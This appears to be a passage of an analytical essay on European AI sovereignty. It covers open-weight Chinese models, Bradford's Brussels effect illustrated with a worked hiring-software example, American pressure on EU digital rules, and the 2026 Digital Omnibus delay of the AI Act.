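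If American companies choose Chinese models even though they can use the strongest American ones, European companies have at least as much reason to do so. Using an open-weight model also avoids part of what happened to Guillou. A hospital that runs one on its own machines sends no data to China, and the developer cannot switch it off. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 because of how the Chinese company handled personal data. That objection does not apply to a copy that an Italian hospital runs itself.

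Because of their training, Chinese models often avoid or distort subjects that Beijing censors, and a customer may not notice. In this respect a service does carry its makers' politics abroad, as Innerarity's talk of competing models suggests. But anyone who has a copy of a model can retrain it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about censored subjects. Europe could do the same, and it has its own open-weight developer, Mistral, in Paris. It would still depend on foreign chips, and on Chinese laboratories continuing to publish their best work.

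### Does a model need its own industry?

The Spanish socialist foundation Fundación Pablo Iglesias (2026) regards AI as an infrastructure of power that belongs to whoever controls the chips, cloud, data, models and distribution channels. Bria likewise argues that control of infrastructure now determines geopolitical influence. By that standard, Europe regulates other people's technology but has no model of its own, and IP Quarterly calls the Union "a spectator".

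The opposing view is that a model consists primarily of rules and institutions, not firms. Patroni Griffi (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, treats the Union's digital laws up to the AI Act as "applied constitutionalism". A state can guarantee a free press without owning a newspaper, and on this view Europe can guarantee rights over AI that it did not build. Innerarity is closer to this side. He writes in the book that philosophers care less about how to regulate than about what makes regulation legitimate, and warns that applying a "legal technology" to a computing technology is not enough if nobody understands what it is dealing with. He does not say in these texts how much industry the European model needs.

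The market shares do not settle whether the rules-first view is right, since Amazon can hold much of the European cloud market and still owe its customers everything the GDPR requires. Guillou's case counts more heavily against that view, because the Union already had a rule it could use. Its 1996 blocking statute can forbid European companies to comply with listed foreign sanctions. Guillou asked the Union to use it, and it might have helped him with European banks. But when the Union extended the statute to renewed American sanctions on Iran in 2018, most large European companies left Iran anyway, because they feared losing the American market more than a European penalty. To be effective, such a rule needs banks, payment networks and software that do not depend on the United States.

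That is a smaller demand than parity with American and Chinese laboratories, and the Union's technological sovereignty package of 2026 partly addresses it. The Commission announced the Cloud and AI Development Act, now part of the package, in its *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025. It wanted to at least triple the Union's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to have the most critical public uses run on secure European clouds. The same plan foresaw up to five "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. The cloud act and the second Chips Act will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states' governments approve them. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, a Carnegie Europe paper, also wants this kind of investment, but warns that by turning towards deregulation the Union could lose democratic oversight and its credibility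 as a setter of norms.

Whether a fallback is enough depends on how much the best models matter. Sánchez (2026) argues in *Europa no puede perder también la revolución de la Inteligencia Artificial* that the most powerful models will be essential for competing in industries that Europe leads today. If so, a Europe with secure clouds and second-best models would keep its rules but lose the industries that pay for its public services, and its citizens would have good reason to ask about results. A model some months behind the best is probably good enough for a hospital that wants to summarise patient records, but it may not be for a company designing drugs or aircraft against competitors with better models.

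## The Brussels effect and whether Europe can lead by regulating

Even if Europe's AI models are second-best, it might still set rules for the best ones, because the companies that build them want to sell to its 450 million people. Anu Bradford named this kind of influence the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Bendiek (2023) quotes her as saying that it gives the Union an "unprecedented and deeply underestimated" power over global commerce. The Union makes rules for its own market, and many companies then find it cheaper to follow them everywhere, so the rules spread without treaties or coercion.

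### The mechanism and its five conditions

Apple's iPhone shows the de facto effect, in which companies choose to follow EU rules worldwide. In 2022 the EU required new phones to use a common charging port, USB-C. Apple had resisted, but a year later it put the port on all its new iPhones worldwide. The de jure effect happens when other governments copy an EU rule into their own law, as Brazil did in 2018 with a data protection law close to the GDPR. The first effect can lead to the second, because a company that already follows European rules has a reason to want its competitors at home to follow them too.

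Bradford thinks EU rules spread in this way only under five conditions:

1. The EU market must be large enough that leaving it would cost a company more than complying.
2. The Union needs regulatory capacity, meaning experts who can write workable rules and officials who are able and willing to enforce them.
3. Its rules must be strict. A company that wants a single product for the whole world builds it for the most demanding large market.
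4. The targets of the rules must be unable to move away. European consumers stay in Europe wherever a seller puts its headquarters, whereas an investor can often escape a financial rule by moving the money.
5. Products must be costly to split by market, for technical, legal or economic reasons.

Digital services often fail the fifth condition. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Microsoft offered the law's main rights to consumers worldwide. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America out of their contracts with its Irish subsidiary so that the law would not cover them. Apple changed its charging port everywhere, but in 2024 it opened the iPhone to rival app stores only in the Union, where the Digital Markets Act required it. Japanese users got them at the end of 2025, after Japan had passed a similar law.

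### A worked example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose an American company sells software for ranking job applicants, a high-risk use under the AI Act. It earns 20 million euros a year in the EU and 80 million elsewhere, before any cost of complying with EU rules. Testing, documentation and human oversight would cost it 6 million a year.

If the company keeps a second version for the rest of the world, it pays another 5 million for separate code, data and engineers, and earns 100 − 6 − 5 = 89 million. If it sells the European version everywhere, it avoids that expense but loses 3 million because some customers abroad prefer a cheaper rival, so it earns 100 − 6 − 3 = 91 million. It would earn 80 million if it left the EU market. The company therefore applies EU rules everywhere, and an applicant in Ohio gets European safeguards that no American law requires.

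Small changes in the figures reverse the decision (profits in millions of euros, with the best choice in bold):

| | Two versions | EU rules everywhere | Leave the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 89 | **91** | 80 |
| A second version costs 1 million instead of 5 | **93** | 91 | 80 |
| The EU market earns 8 million instead of 20 | 77 | 79 | **80** |

The company can apply EU rules abroad or keep a separate version for other markets, and it chooses whichever costs less. It stays in Europe if its profit there exceeds that cost plus the cost of compliance. If a separate version is cheap enough, the applicant in Ohio loses the safeguards while an applicant in Seville keeps them, so the Brussels effect can disappear without any loss of protection in Europe. If the European market is too small to cover the costs, the company leaves and the applicant in Seville loses the product.

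Companies have already withheld AI products from Europe. In 2024 Meta held back a version of its Llama model that could process images, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

### Innerarity on regulation as a source of power

Innerarity does not use Bradford's term "Brussels effect" in his summaries of the 2021 paper and the 2023 chapter, or in his 2024 interview on sovereignty, and he neither relies on the theory nor criticises it in these texts. His editors, Bongardt and Torres, do use the term.

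Innerarity's outward sovereignty needs a mechanism like the Brussels effect, though. He does not expect a binding global treaty, so the European model is most likely to spread through the market and voluntary imitation, which Bradford calls the de facto and de jure Brussels effects.

Innerarity clearly thinks of law as a form of power, since he sets the Union's laws beside China's firewall. But when he praises the Union as a regulator, he is discussing how politics can govern a technology, and he doesn't say that foreign companies or governments will follow. He criticizes lawmakers for regulating technology they don't understand, but he doesn't say that Europe has too many rules.

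Two of Innerarity's other ideas fit poorly with the Brussels effect. In the 2023 chapter, he writes that the internet's global architecture has left states little room to intervene. Bradford's mechanism depends on that same architecture, because a company that runs one service worldwide has a reason to run it under one set of rules. Innerarity also sees the fragmentation of digital space as an attempt to spread power more evenly. Fragmentation would make it easier for companies to confine European rules to Europe, since a company that already runs separate services for separate countries saves little by harmonising them.

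The two halves of his definition can conflict for a similar reason. The defensive policy Lucenti describes may protect Europeans well, but if European suppliers replaced the American company in Europe, that company would have no reason to follow EU rules anywhere.

Enrique Dans, who teaches innovation at IE University in Spain, makes the familiar charge in *Geopolítica tecnológica* (2026) that Europe regulates while others innovate. He calls it an illusion that regulation is enough, and wants a serious industrial policy, sustained investment in digital and energy infrastructure, and European computing capacity. Two months later, in Invertia's *Los no alineados digitales* (2026), he wrote that Europe has too often confused sovereignty with regulation. He contrasted this with China's ten-year manufacturing plan, which the West had ridiculed until it worked. Senior officials share the worry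 about innovation. IE University's *Europe's Digital Dilemma* quotes Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, as saying that the digital revolution has left the Union "trailing behind".

Innerarity does not answer this charge directly in the texts discussed here. When he defended deliberation to Silverio, he was replying to people who find European procedures too slow, whereas Dans objects that Europe builds too little. Europe can deliberate carefully and still build data centres. On research, Innerarity is closer to Dans than one might expect, since he opposed a pause in AI training partly because it would stop useful work.

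Bradford answered the charge in a 2024 article, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, which attributes Europe's lag mainly to a divided single market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting foreign talent. The timing partly supports her, since Google and Amazon were already giants before the GDPR applied. But even if she is right, that does not show that regulation can make up for the lag.

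### The forecasts for AI

The AI Act was supposed to repeat the success of the GDPR. When negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, the Council of the EU said it could set a global standard and promote the European approach abroad (*Claroscuros del “efecto Bruselas” del Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial*, 2025). Siegmann and Anderljung had examined that hope in detail in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), three months before the release of ChatGPT, when the Act was still a proposal. They tentatively concluded that both the de facto and the de jure effect were likely for parts of the law.

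Siegmann and Anderljung adapted Bradford's conditions to AI. They treat inelasticity, for example, as mainly a matter of demand, meaning whether customers keep buying when compliance makes a product more expensive or worse. They also examined when in development a company has to split a product into separate versions. A company can switch a label on or off by country at the last moment. But if a rule affects a basic feature, the company has to separate the versions early and maintain both, which is expensive and makes it more attractive to sell a single version.

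They estimated that high-risk systems made up 5 to 15 per cent of the EU market for AI, and they did not expect European rules to spread abroad for all of them. They thought this was likely for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, which multinational companies sell in many countries, but unlikely for credit scoring and many government uses, whose markets are more regional. They thought the requirements for risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity were especially likely to spread.

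Nobody can check most of this forecast because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. Siegmann and Anderljung were right that lawmakers might add rules for general-purpose models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Union's voluntary code of practice for them, while Meta refused and Elon Musk's xAI signed only its safety chapter. This looks like a de facto effect, since these companies sell much the same models everywhere. But several of them had published safety frameworks before the code existed, so it is hard to say how much they changed because of Europe.

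Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de jure Brussels effect, in which other governments copy EU rules. Governments might do so because they think the rules are good, meet them in international bodies, want to make things easier for companies that already comply, or want easier trade with Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to borrow from the rules, though they did not expect it to adopt the protections against the state's own use of AI.

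In *Inteligencia artificial (i)*, Arnal and Jorge (2023) expected the EU's AI law to have a weaker Brussels effect than earlier EU laws. They pointed to undemocratic models of regulation, agreements among small groups of countries, and places with no rules. They warned that such divergence could harm even countries with solid laws. The record since then is mixed. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, resembles the European one in its special duties for "high-impact" systems, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, less than 20,000 euros. Canada's bill, which also singled out high-impact systems, lapsed when Parliament was suspended in January 2025.

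### What spreads when the AI Act spreads

In *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), Marco Almada and Anca Radu argue that the AI Act could spread without carrying European values with it, because lawmakers modelled it on EU product safety law. Under that law, a manufacturer assesses a product against technical standards, keeps the paperwork, and adds a CE mark before selling it. This works well for a toaster, because engineers can measure whether it gives people electric shocks. But whether a hiring system treats women fairly is partly a legal and moral question, which a technical standard can't settle in advance.

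Inside the Union, other laws make up for some of this weakness. An applicant can rely on the GDPR, equality law and courts that apply the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. A country that copied only the AI Act would get documentation and tests without these protections. Almada and Radu add that the Union also tried to shape the Council of Europe's separate treaty on AI along the lines of the Act, which could narrow the alternatives.

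Their argument matters more for Innerarity's proposal than doubts about how far the Act will spread. He wants Europe to assert a model that he distinguishes by its relation between state and citizen. When the company in the example sells its European version in Ohio, the applicant there gets a better-tested product, but no authority that can fine the company for breaking the European rules and no vote for the people who wrote them. The de facto effect can therefore export the technical part of the European model without the democratic part. A country that copied the law would adopt more of the model, provided it had independent courts and regulators.

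Ben Crum, in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), compares the Brussels effect and experimentalism as ways of setting global standards. Under experimentalism, lawmakers agree on broad goals, let regulators and companies try different ways of reaching them, and revise the rules as they learn. The AI Act has some of these features, since it leaves much of the detail to later standards and guidelines. This suits a fast-changing technology but makes the Act harder for other countries to copy, because Europe is still working out the rules. Experimentalism fits Innerarity's image of sailors repairing their ship at sea better than the Brussels effect does.

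Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher and former Hong Kong legislator, wants Europe to move from exporting regulation to what he calls genuine governance. In his 2025 essay for the European Liberal Forum, *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, he says Europe must turn its regulatory strength into strategic capability while balancing human rights, innovation and digital sovereignty. In practice, this could mean a regulator with enough engineers and computing power to test models itself instead of relying on the developer's description. That would strengthen regulatory capacity, Bradford's second condition, and partly address Innerarity's worry about lawmakers who do not understand the technology.

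### American pressure

Since 2025 the United States has put pressure on the governments and individuals behind European digital rules. In February of that year President Trump threatened tariffs against governments that tax, fine or regulate American technology companies in ways he considers unfair. In December the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X 120 million euros under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online content. Less than three weeks later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country. Fernández (2026) notes in *Tecnología, geopolítica y soberanía* that the Union put off publishing its Technological Sovereignty Package three times in early 2026, and that the press blamed American pressure.

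Tariffs affect regulatory capacity, which in Bradford's sense includes the will to enforce, but they do not shrink the European market for an AI company or allow its customers to move away. In her account, a company weighs one cost against another, but the threat of tariffs forces the Union to do the same. If it fines an American platform, German carmakers could lose sales in the United States, and the officials who enforce digital law have no say over that trade.

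In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. He warned that they might break American law if they censored Americans or weakened their data security to satisfy foreign governments. He was also concerned that companies might apply one policy everywhere to simplify compliance, which is the behaviour that produces the de facto Brussels effect.

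Ferguson's letter was about speech and encryption, and it does not have the force of a court ruling. But if a similar warning covered hiring software, and the company in the example put the legal risk at 3 million euros a year, selling the European version everywhere would earn 88 million, while keeping two versions would earn 89 million. The company would split its product, and the applicant in Ohio would lose the European safeguards even though the Union had not changed its law.

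The United States also uses trade agreements to counter the de jure effect. In November 2025 South Korea promised that its rules on digital services, including online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. It can still copy European rules, but it now has to consider whether the United States will treat the copy as a barrier. IE University's *The Geopolitics of the Digital Revolution* concludes from the backlash against European enforcement that regulatory authority alone is increasingly insufficient. For Innerarity's outward sovereignty, this means that even if the European model is attractive, whether other countries adopt it depends partly on what a third party can threaten them with.

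### The Digital Omnibus: repair or retreat

The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reported that those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect particularly likely for AI in such products. *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* (de la Serna, 2026) reported that new transparency duties would begin in August as planned, while people would wait longer for protection against AI tools used in employment and migration.

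The case for calling this a repair starts with the technical standards. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and European standards bodies are supposed to define that for each kind of system. The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline. Several member states were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the law. If the duties had started on time, careful companies would have spent money guessing what the law required, while careless ones would have had little reason to fear enforcement. Foreign governments would have seen a strict law that did not work and had less reason to follow the European model.

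Companies and regulators could use the extra time to learn. Hidalgo (2026), in *Qué es un 'sandbox', la infraestructura que Europa necesita*, proposes a common European system of regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under official supervision before selling them. He says this would give companies better support in meeting the rules without relaxing them. Hidalgo is AI director at Adigital, a Spanish association of digital companies, which has an interest in the rules being applied gently at first. His proposal would still help regulators see how high-risk systems behave before having to judge them.

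The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning apps that undress people in photographs without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission (December 2026) announced in "AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying". The new prohibition suggests that the Union was not simply giving up on regulation.

Those who see a retreat can point beyond the Omnibus itself to two proposals that the Commission withdrew together in 2025. One, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for people harmed by an AI system to prove their case in court. The other was a regulation on the privacy of electronic communications. IE University warned in a policy brief that these withdrawals could erode the Union's credibility as a global standard-setter. Neither proposal was waiting for a technical standard, so the argument for repair does not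 apply to them.

In Bradford's terms, the postponement temporarily gives up strictness in the hope of gaining capacity. It does not change the size of the market or where its consumers are. Until December 2027, the company with the hiring software can sell its existing version everywhere and earn the full 100 million. It has no European version to sell in Ohio, so this part of the law has no de facto effect there yet. A rival that prepared on time has paid for compliance that the law does not yet require, and it may be slower to prepare next time. Lawmakers elsewhere will also notice the delay. Chile's government proposed a risk-based AI law in 2024, and *Geopolítica de la IA (XV)* (2026), a column in Santiago's El Mostrador, took Europe's recalibration as a sign that good principles and laws are not enough without the material power to make them matter.

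Innerarity takes no position on the Omnibus in the texts discussed here. His view that lawmakers must repair their rules as they go supports revising a law based on experience, but the Union had no experience of the high-risk duties because they have never applied. It did learn that its institutions were not ready, which is a good reason for one delay. A second delay would be hard to excuse if the standards are finished and the authorities have staff by December 2027.
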